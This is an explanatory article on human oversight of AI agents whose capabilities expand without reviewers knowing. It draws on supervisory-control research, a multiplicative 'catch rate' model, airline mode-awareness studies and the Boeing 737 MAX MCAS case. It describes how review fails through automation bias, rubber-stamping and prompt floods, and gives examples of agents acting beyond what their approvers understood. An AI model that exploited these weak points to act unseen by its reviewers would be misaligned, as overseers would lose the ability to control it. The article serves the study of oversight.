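# Human oversight of AI agents whose capabilities grow without their reviewers knowing

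## How an agent's powers can outgrow its review

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools to do things like search files, run code, send messages and place orders. Human oversight means that a person approves the agent's actions, watches them or can stop them. For example, an office manager approves an agent that reads the staff calendar and reports when people are free. Some weeks later, the company behind the calendar tool updates it so that it can also send invitations, but nobody tells the manager. The next time the agent asks to use the calendar, she sees the same approval screen as before and approves the request, and the agent sends invitations to clients.

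An agent's *action space* is everything it can do at a given moment with its tools, permissions, credentials and skill. *Silent expansion* is growth of that space that nobody reports to the agent's reviewers. Reviewers here include anyone who approves, watches or can stop the agent's actions, even an ordinary user who answers approval prompts. An expansion is silent if the person whose approval the office relies on never hears of it, even if customers asked for the update and its release notes are public. It does not require a hacker or a dishonest supplier.

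### Five ways to grow

The most visible kind of growth is a new tool, such as when someone connects the office agent to the e-mail system. An existing tool can also change while keeping its name, as the calendar did. Many agents fetch their tool descriptions from outside servers through a shared protocol, so this can happen without the office installing anything. An agent's credentials can also come to give it more access while every tool stays the same. If an administrator adds the agent's account to a group that can open the directors' calendars, a tool that used to show forty calendars now shows fifty, with the same description as before.

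A better model can let an agent do more even when its tools and credentials stay the same. For example, an agent may have permission to run code but write scripts that fail. If a new model writes scripts that work, the same permission lets the agent do much more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this difficulty as capability unpredictability, meaning that generative systems show abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated and that do not work reliably.

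Finally, an agent can combine permitted actions in a new way. Reading a director's diary and posting to the company's public page are each harmless, but an agent that does both can publish where the director will be sleeping on Thursday. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences of three, and a twenty-first action adds 1,261 more. Because the definition of an action space includes skill, a sequence enters the space only when the agent becomes able to find it and carry it out. The space can therefore grow even though the sequences were possible from the first day. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list all the sequences, or all the failures, before deployment.

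Much regulation assumes that systems are more stable than agents are. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find three unstated assumptions in the European Union's AI Act: that a system has a meaningful boundary when it enters use, that its risks stay roughly the same afterwards, and that responsibility for it can be assigned to people and firms with clearly separate roles. They think these assumptions may work well enough for many conventional systems but fail easily for agents.

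### The person who reviews

Long before language models, engineers studied *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and steps in when needed. An early source is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares the operator to a manager who gives staff general directions and receives summaries back. It divides the work into a cycle of five steps, in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience in order to plan better. Silent expansion undermines the last step. What the office manager learned about the calendar agent in its first weeks was correct then, but she keeps relying on it after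 it no longer is.

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what a system is doing. In the standard account, from the 1990s, the engineer Mica Endsley distinguishes three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. The manager perceives the request but misunderstands it as a request to read, so she doesn't foresee data leaving the company.

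Her misunderstanding comes from her *mental model*, the working idea a person has of what a system can do and when it fails. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that an operator's model may differ a good deal from the real system, and that even the designer's model may not match it completely. Mental models are also hard to discover, because people often cannot describe theirs, or describe one thing and do another. *On looking into the black box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) reviews the search for better methods. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest asking operators for the probability of each response the system might make to an action, then comparing their answers with what happens. An operator who makes many confident predictions that fail needs better training or better information. This test would suit agents well, because giving it to reviewers the day after an update would show whether they had noticed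 the change.

*Automation bias* is a separate weakness. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it as the use of an automated aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) adopt in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. It leads people to fail to act when the system raises no alarm (errors of omission) and to follow the system against contrary evidence (errors of commission). Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both experts and novices show the bias and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it erodes people's ability to meaningfully control AI systems. Sterz and colleagues add that the bias is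 especially likely when a system works well, since it is then rational to attend to something else. A growing agent's good record with its old powers therefore makes people less watchful when it first uses new ones.

*Rubber-stamping* is approving something without examining it. Automation bias, boredom and time pressure can each cause it. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites guidance from the British data-protection regulator under which a decision can still count as solely automated even though a human has "rubberstamped" it. The risk is greater with agents because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the reviewer is usually also the user. She wants the task finished, and each approval prompt delays it.

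### What makes oversight effective

Laws and guidelines often ask for "effective" or "meaningful" human oversight, which Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. Since the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, they argue, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not allow;
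- epistemic access: she knows enough about her decision situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and which action would avert them;
- self-control: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which a job so dull that any normal person's mind wanders may prevent;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses these conditions and adds principles from research on work, on the grounds that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions when their job is motivating and satisfying.

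The office manager lacks only one of the four conditions, epistemic access, which she lost when another company changed its product. She can still refuse a request, she is awake, and she means well. On Sterz and colleagues' account, the first three conditions, which include epistemic access, together make a person morally responsible. A manager who could not have known about the update is therefore not responsible for the invitations, although the log will show that she approved them.

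Article 14 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system can properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for unexpected performance. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent is not necessarily high-risk under the Act, and that legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

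Green doubts that human oversight of government algorithms works. He surveyed 41 policy documents, of which twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies assign to them. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges depart from the advice of risk-assessment algorithms, they typically make worse decisions, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output, the usual remedy, can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. His second objection is that ineffective oversight gives false comfort and shifts blame from those who chose the system to those who operate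 it. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

The evidence is mixed. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues count such cases in favour of oversight. Much of his material also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where the overseer has to check a forecast that is on average better than her own. Judging whether to approve an agent's actions is often easier. The office manager knows better than any model whether she wants forty clients invited to a meeting, but nobody has told her that this is what she is deciding. Green's pessimism about human judgement therefore applies only partly to agents, though his point about blame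 applies fully. His remedy also needs an addition, because evidence that oversight works holds only for the system that was tested, and an agent may have gained capabilities since then.

### The catch rate

How much review is worth can be put as a single number, the *catch rate*: the share of an agent's dangerous actions that review stops. For a reviewer to stop an action, four things have to happen in order, and the catch rate is the product of their probabilities:

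catch rate = P(the action reaches a reviewer) × P(the reviewer attends to it) × P(the reviewer recognises the danger) × P(the reviewer can stop it in time)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The third, for example, is the chance that the reviewer recognises the danger in an action that has reached her and got her attention. Multiplying the four probabilities follows the chain rule and gives the exact chance of a catch, provided that a catch needs all four steps. This excludes cases where a reviewer who was not looking happens to refuse a dangerous action. With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, none of which looks alarming alone, the result is 0.24, so about three in four dangerous actions get through.

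The four factors correspond roughly to the conditions for effective oversight. Epistemic access corresponds to the first and third factors, self-control to the second, and causal power to the fourth. No factor represents fitting intentions, so the formula assumes a willing reviewer.

Silent expansion lowers the first and third factors. The first falls because someone decided earlier which actions should go to a person. If the manager once ticked "always allow" for the calendar, that permission may now cover sending as well as reading, and no prompt appears. The third falls because she judges the actions that do reach her by an outdated understanding of the agent. A flood of prompts affects the second factor, attention. The table gives illustrative values for each case.

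| Illustrative case | Reaches reviewer | Attends | Recognises danger | Stops in time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers the reviewer knows about | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Powers gained by silent expansion | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Known powers, agent asks about every action | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Silently gained powers, agent asks about every action | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

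With the table's numbers, making the agent ask about everything, the obvious response to silent expansion, makes oversight worse. For known powers, it raises the first factor from 0.9 to 1.0, which helps only if attention stays above 0.45, but attention drops to 0.2. For silently gained powers, the first factor rises more, from 0.6 to 1.0, but the fall in attention still outweighs the gain. The extra prompts also don't improve recognition, because a reviewer who believes that the tool can only read will believe it at every prompt. Whether attention really falls to 0.2 is an empirical question.

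Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the catch rate, and the same improvement raises it most when made to the lowest factor. In the first row, making the stop button perfect, a gain of 0.1, would raise the catch rate from 0.24 to 0.27, while the same gain in attention would raise it to 0.29. The fourth factor may change too. A reviewer can cancel a draft any time before it is sent, but cannot stop an invitation the agent has already sent, so an agent that gains the power to send as well as read may leave reviewers less time to step in.

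The catch rate doesn't penalize refusing safe requests, so a manager who refused every request would score very well and make the agent useless. It is also an average over the dangerous actions an agent attempts, and silent expansion changes that mix. If half of those actions now come through powers the manager doesn't know about, her overall rate in the example is 0.16, the mean of 0.24 for known powers and 0.08 for unknown ones. An office that tests her only on the kinds of request it had in mind when it approved the agent will still measure 0.24.

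## Airline pilots and autopilot modes they did not expect

Since the 1980s many airliners have carried a flight management system, a computer that can fly a planned route from take-off to landing while the pilots supervise. The pilots type in the route and use a separate panel to set targets for speed, heading, altitude and rate of climb. The system has several *modes*, which are different sets of rules for controlling the aircraft to meet these targets. Abbreviations on each pilot's main display show which modes are active. *Mode awareness* is the ability to track what the system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Without it, crews experience *automation surprises*, in which the aircraft does something they did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

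### How modes change without a command

A mode can change by itself when the aircraft reaches a target. For example, the system switches from climbing to holding altitude at the altitude the pilot selected. A mode can also change to keep the aircraft safe. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give an example from the Boeing 737-300, whose pilots can select "vertical speed" mode and set a fixed rate of climb. If the climb is too steep, the aircraft slows down, and once its speed leaves the target range, the system switches to "level change" mode, which maintains a safe speed. The rate of climb can then change dramatically without either pilot touching anything.

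The same input can also have different effects in different modes. In 1990 an Airbus A320 was approaching Bangalore when a pilot selected a lower altitude. Pilots normally start an "open descent" by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling the knob. But this aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, where selecting a lower one was enough to start the descent. In an open descent the engines go to idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by losing height, and the system ignores any altitude limits in the planned route. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to speed up and prevent the crash. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to its old target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one.

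Displays can add to the confusion. On one airliner, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, a quarter of the other rate.

### What pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of them agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are uncertain, but the reported incidents are still informative. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. In another 25, pilots could not follow how the system calculated a descent, so they could not always anticipate it. One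 crew, told to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, never corrected the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started its descent, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the system made the aircraft dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

To test knowledge directly, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with the 737-300's automation, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control. During quiet phases, the researchers asked the pilots what the system would do next, or what they would do if something went wrong.

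| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine work, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern | Fewer than 6 had difficulty |
| Explain how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 left out a necessary step |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 15 could not name both |
| Say at what altitude the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 15 could not |
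| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode | 7 knew no way, and 7 more mixed methods that work with methods that do not |

Sarter and Woods chose the tasks because other pilots had reported trouble with them, so these results are not failure rates for ordinary flights. Several results also depend on what pilots said they would do. But the experiment shows that people can operate a system competently every day and still be unable to predict what it will do in unusual conditions. The experiment also resembles the prediction test that Sheridan and Hennessy proposed.

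### Not knowing and not noticing

Pilots may miss something the automation does because they never learned it could do that, or because they knew but did not notice. In the aborted take-off, pilots had to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Thirteen pilots did not understand how the autothrottle works during take-off. Three understood it but did not apply what they knew, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. Four gave the right answer, though one of them thought it was just standard procedure and could not say why it mattered.

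To test whether pilots noticed a change, the researchers also cut the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, during the final descent. Its indicator vanished from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. About half also did not know what the failure would cause.

Failing to notice a change lowers the attention factor in the catch rate, and missing knowledge lowers the recognition factor. Silent expansion is closer to missing knowledge. A pilot who never learned that vertical speed mode can switch itself off has no reason to watch for it, just as the office manager has no reason to suspect her calendar tool. But the pilot could have read about the mode in a manual from the start, whereas the manager's knowledge was correct until somebody changed the tool.

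People are also poor at noticing such gaps in their own knowledge. After the simulated flight, one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots rely on a few familiar methods, so they seldom meet situations that would reveal what they don't know. In the survey, 67% of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft said they understood every mode, compared with 28% of those with less experience. The simulator results suggest that some of this confidence was misplaced. When asked what happens if a climb in vertical speed mode is too steep, none of the six newcomers knew, and five of the 14 experienced pilots did not know either.

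Another case from the survey is much closer to silent expansion. During the survey, the airline's aircraft were running three slightly different versions of the flight management software, which required different formats for some entries. Fifty-four reports concerned entries the computer rejected for this reason. The pilots' knowledge was correct, but for another version. The error message, "Invalid Entry", did not help them find the right format, and some of the resulting delays contributed to aircraft breaking altitude restrictions. Hardware differences can have the same effect. The Flight Safety Foundation published observations from 60 flights, including one at an airline where a few of the 737s needed an extra step to set the cabin pressurisation. The first officer left out that step, perhaps because he was following the routine for the more common aircraft.

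These version differences mostly caused problems that pilots could see, because the computer rejected their entries. An agent that has gained a new capability still accepts the same requests as before, so its user gets no such sign of the change.

### Noticing on more automated aircraft

Sarter and Woods later ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy than the 737-300's. Pilots still made mode errors and were still surprised by the automation, but they now had more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. On a simpler machine, a person who has lost track of the mode usually has to act before harm follows, whereas a more autonomous system can cause harm by continuing on its own while the person mistakenly does nothing.

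A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois then tracked the eyes of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how the researchers artificially changed a mode indication three times to see whether the pilots noticed. The results, published in 2007, showed that pilots watched basic figures such as speed and altitude far more than the mode indications. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic changes. In other cases they saw the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman conclude more generally that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it, and that people can also be aware of things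 they have not looked at.

### Why monitoring is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator must also monitor a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than he does. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The operator must still take over when something goes wrong, though he has had little practice.

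Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Volunteers steered a cursor and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults in a set of gauges, and they had to catch the faults it missed. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The volunteers caught 82% of the missed faults when reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the missed faults. The loss of attention therefore came from steady automation combined with other work. People who delegate a task to an agent are normally in the same situation, because they delegate so that they can do something else. The percentages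 do not transfer to agents, because even the reliable version missed one fault in eight, far more than most people would tolerate from an agent.

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how much of a decision people should leave to automation. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, either alone or with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. At the lowest level of automation the program only recommended an option, and at the highest it decided alone. When the program failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without the program, and they had understood the situation less well. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels, and Endsley and Kiris attribute it mainly to people passively receiving information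 instead of actively working through it.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in their meta-analysis *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as AI agents do by design. The finding is an average over different tasks, and it concerns failures of automation whose abilities stayed the same. It is evidence of how well people notice and handle failures, but not direct evidence of how well they oversee abilities they don't know about.

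### What helps

Supervisors can remain aware under some conditions. People in the Parasuraman experiments stayed aware when they had no other task, and did much better when the automation's reliability varied. Intermediate levels of automation also helped in Endsley and Kiris's work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* develops the same idea by dividing control into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, each of which designers can assign to the person, the computer or both.

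Automation surprises do not usually end badly, either. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* compared crews flying simulators of the traditional DC-9 and its automated successor, the MD-88. The MD-88 crews did no better on any measure, but the differences were generally small. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) explains that pilots and airlines compensate for awkward automation with procedures, personal tricks and rules against using certain features. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on MAN4GEN, a European research project, describes modern automated airliners as extremely safe, but notes a steady rise in accidents attributed to problems with crews' ability to understand and respond to unexpected situations.

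Experience helps with some problems. In the 737-300 simulator, five of the six newcomers at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. But Mumaw notes that courses for pilots moving to a new aircraft teach only the basics of the automation and leave them to learn the rest on the job, with little feedback and no teacher. He wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" mental model that would let them reason about unfamiliar situations. Woods and Sarter report that airlines were shortening their training even as the automation gave pilots more to learn.

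According to Mumaw, in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, a handful of new display designs removed or reduced pilots' confusion in tests, yet the newest jets still have much the same displays as before. He blames economics, because a new display can mean more training, more certification risk and the loss of a common type rating, which lets pilots fly several versions of an aircraft on one qualification. Concern about losing this rating also shaped the Boeing 737 MAX. Mumaw instead proposes adding a screen that shows in simple graphics what the system is doing now and will do next. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, in their review *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, also found predictive displays promising, but warn that designers can hardly add to existing mode displays without overloading people.

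Woods and Sarter say a better display should draw attention to changes, show what should happen next, and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance. They reject the simpler remedy of telling pilots to look harder because, as one pilot put it, "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." They also warn against adding a separate alarm for each problem, because the alarms would compete for attention when the crew is busiest.

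### From pilots to users of agents

Woods and Sarter find that automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives them weak feedback. All three can easily be true of an AI agent, and its user is worse off than a pilot in two respects. First, pilots have manuals, formal training, regular tests and a colleague in the next seat, and they usually supervise a single aircraft. Second, pilots tend to discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the mode display, often late, but the altimeter at least shows when the aircraft has flown through its assigned altitude. When an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the user's screen may show nothing unusual.

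The user also has advantages over the pilot. An agent that asks for approval waits for an answer, whereas a pilot aborting a take-off has seconds. Unlike a mode change, a prompt also requires a response, so a user who considers each request is closer to Endsley and Kiris's intermediate levels of automation than to passive monitoring. She loses that advantage once she lets the agent run unattended. Sarter and Woods considered a similar arrangement for cockpits, "management by consent", in which every member of the team, human or machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. They thought it could improve mode awareness, but that checking every input would defeat the purpose of sharing the work.

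The cockpit studies are better evidence of what people don't know than of how often they would approve a dangerous action. Pilots with about 1,000 hours of experience had gaps in their knowledge of a system whose modes were finite and documented, so ordinary users probably have at least as many gaps in their knowledge of an agent. More training could close many of the pilots' gaps, but users whose agent changes after their training would also need to be told what had changed.

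## The Boeing 737 MAX flight control that gained authority during design

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that its pilots' manuals did not describe, unlike the modes that pilots misunderstood in the cockpit experiments. Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful a year before the aircraft's approval. MCAS contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

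Several official inquiries traced who had known about the change. The US Department of Transportation's independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reported twice on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. It first compiled a timeline without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020), and in February 2021 it published an audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and they judge Boeing and the FAA more harshly than the auditors do.

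### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus by putting larger engines on the existing 737. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher because there was too little room under the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust could push an already high nose higher. In one steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules require a smooth force.

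Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high and the pilots were flying by hand, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them.

In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS work at low speed too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

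That limit applied to each activation, not to the total. A pilot could bring the nose back up with the electric trim switches, but five seconds after he released them, MCAS would move the stabiliser again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Each new movement started from the stabiliser's current position, so two uncorrected activations could move it 5 degrees, compared with 1.2 degrees under the old limit. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two such activations the control column became too heavy to move.

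The wider operating range also made a sensor fault more dangerous. While MCAS still required a high g-force, a false angle reading during an ordinary climb would not have activated it. Without that requirement, a false reading alone activated it on both accident flights.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had little power to push the nose down. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the column.

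### Who knew that MCAS had changed

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser. They wrote in their minutes that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The company did not hide the existence of MCAS from regulators, and it later told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it new. The minutes and Boeing's statement can both be true, but neither shows who knew about the increase in MCAS's power.

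Boeing's engineers knew about the redesign because they had proposed it. Two leaders of the MAX programme approved it on 30 March 2016, but one of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Some engineers also misunderstood MCAS. When one asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor reading was faulty, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either accident flight.

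The FAA's test pilots learned of the change when they flew the aircraft in the summer of 2016. Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff but minimised its significance, according to the second audit, as reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment told auditors he did not know the system's authority had increased when he recommended letting Boeing oversee it. The number of the aircraft's certification plans that the FAA left to Boeing rose from 28 of 87 in late 2013 to 79 of 91 three years later, and to all 91 by March 2017. Boeing revised its hazard assessment after the increase in authority but did not submit the new version to the FAA.

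The FAA official who decided whether pilots' manuals should mention MCAS also did not know about the redesign. About three hours after it was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual and training material, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight. The official agreed, believing that MCAS was still as originally designed. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew of the redesign when he sent the email.

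Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had described the weaker version to Southwest Airlines in 2014, on two slides of a 75-page presentation, but the information did not reach the airline's MAX pilots.

| Group | Knew MCAS existed | Knew its power had grown | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Yes | Yes | Whether the design was safe |
| FAA test pilots | Yes | Yes, from summer 2016 | How the aircraft handled |
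| FAA engineer reviewing the safety assessment | Yes | No | Whether Boeing could oversee the system itself |
| FAA official responsible for the manual | Yes | No | What pilots needed to know |
| Most MAX pilots | No | No | What to do when it went wrong |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR, 2019), an inquiry that included nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. Boeing had also not updated the certification plans to describe the system's wider operating range. The MAX had 88 issue papers, which are documents that examine unusual design questions, but none was about MCAS. The reviewers thought that fully informed FAA staff would probably have required one, and that it would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that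 pilots move with the control column.

Boeing also had not repeated several tests after the redesign, as it acknowledged to the FAA in December 2018. According to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, some of the final flight tests in late 2016 still used the older, weaker MCAS. FAA engineers told the auditors that they did not see a full picture of how the system worked until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash.

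### The four-second assumption

Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it activated by mistake. It assumed that they would treat this as a *runaway stabiliser*, a familiar fault in which the trim motor drives the stabiliser towards one end of its range. To correct it, pilots flip two cutout switches to disconnect the motor and then adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway and complete the procedure within four seconds, and Boeing used the same figure for MCAS.

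In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, one company pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with the fault in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic", meaning that the aircraft would have been lost. The engineer who reported the test asked whether pilots trained on the system would react fast enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not. Boeing settled on the less severe rating, "hazardous", on condition that crews were trained to recognise a runaway and worked as a team. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second result. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had given this result to the FAA, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

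The test showed that a professional test pilot could react too slowly. But two pilots are far too few to establish a typical reaction time, and the test took place more than three years before Boeing strengthened MCAS.

In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. It found that Boeing had considered the activation itself but not all the alarms that the same sensor failure would set off. On a real flight, the control column could shake to warn of a stall while other alerts showed that speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that these alarms add to the pilots' workload. It also found that pilots had responded differently on each of the three flights it studied, and never as Boeing had assumed. The JATR reviewers looked for studies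 that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none.

An MCAS fault also looked different from an ordinary stabiliser runaway. The stabiliser moved for up to ten seconds, stopped when the pilot used the trim switches, and started again five seconds after the pilot released them. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake this for normal Speed Trim operation, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

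### Three flights

The first of the NTSB's three flights took place on 28 October 2018, the day before the Lion Air crash, on the same aircraft. It had just received a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew did not know that MCAS existed, but with the help of an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, they used the cutout switches and landed safely. The switches stop the motor regardless of what is driving it, so the crew did not need to know the cause.

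The next morning, a different crew took off on flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots tried to counter it but did not use the cutout switches. Indonesia's accident report found that the previous crew's log entry had mentioned neither the shaking column nor the cutout procedure, so the new crew lacked information that would have helped them.

The Ethiopian crew flew more than four months later, after several warnings. On 6 November Boeing issued a bulletin to 737 MAX operators, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. The bulletin said that a faulty sensor could make the stabiliser push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time, that the movement could start again after five seconds, and that the cutout switches would stop it. It listed nine possible symptoms. Neither document mentioned MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference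 to it from a draft of its directive. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November.

These warnings gave pilots instructions but left the aircraft unchanged, and they omitted that many of the symptoms could appear at once. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the startle of a sudden crisis "interferes with one's ability to quickly analyze" it. On flight 302, MCAS commanded the nose down four times. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the crew used the cutout switches but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. The recorded data show that electric trim was working again shortly before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. The crew had apparently recognised the problem but could not stop it in time.

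In terms of the catch rate, the Lion Air crew failed to recognize the danger, and the Ethiopian crew failed at the last step, stopping it in time. Better information could have helped far more with recognizing the danger than with stopping it.

### How much the unseen authority mattered

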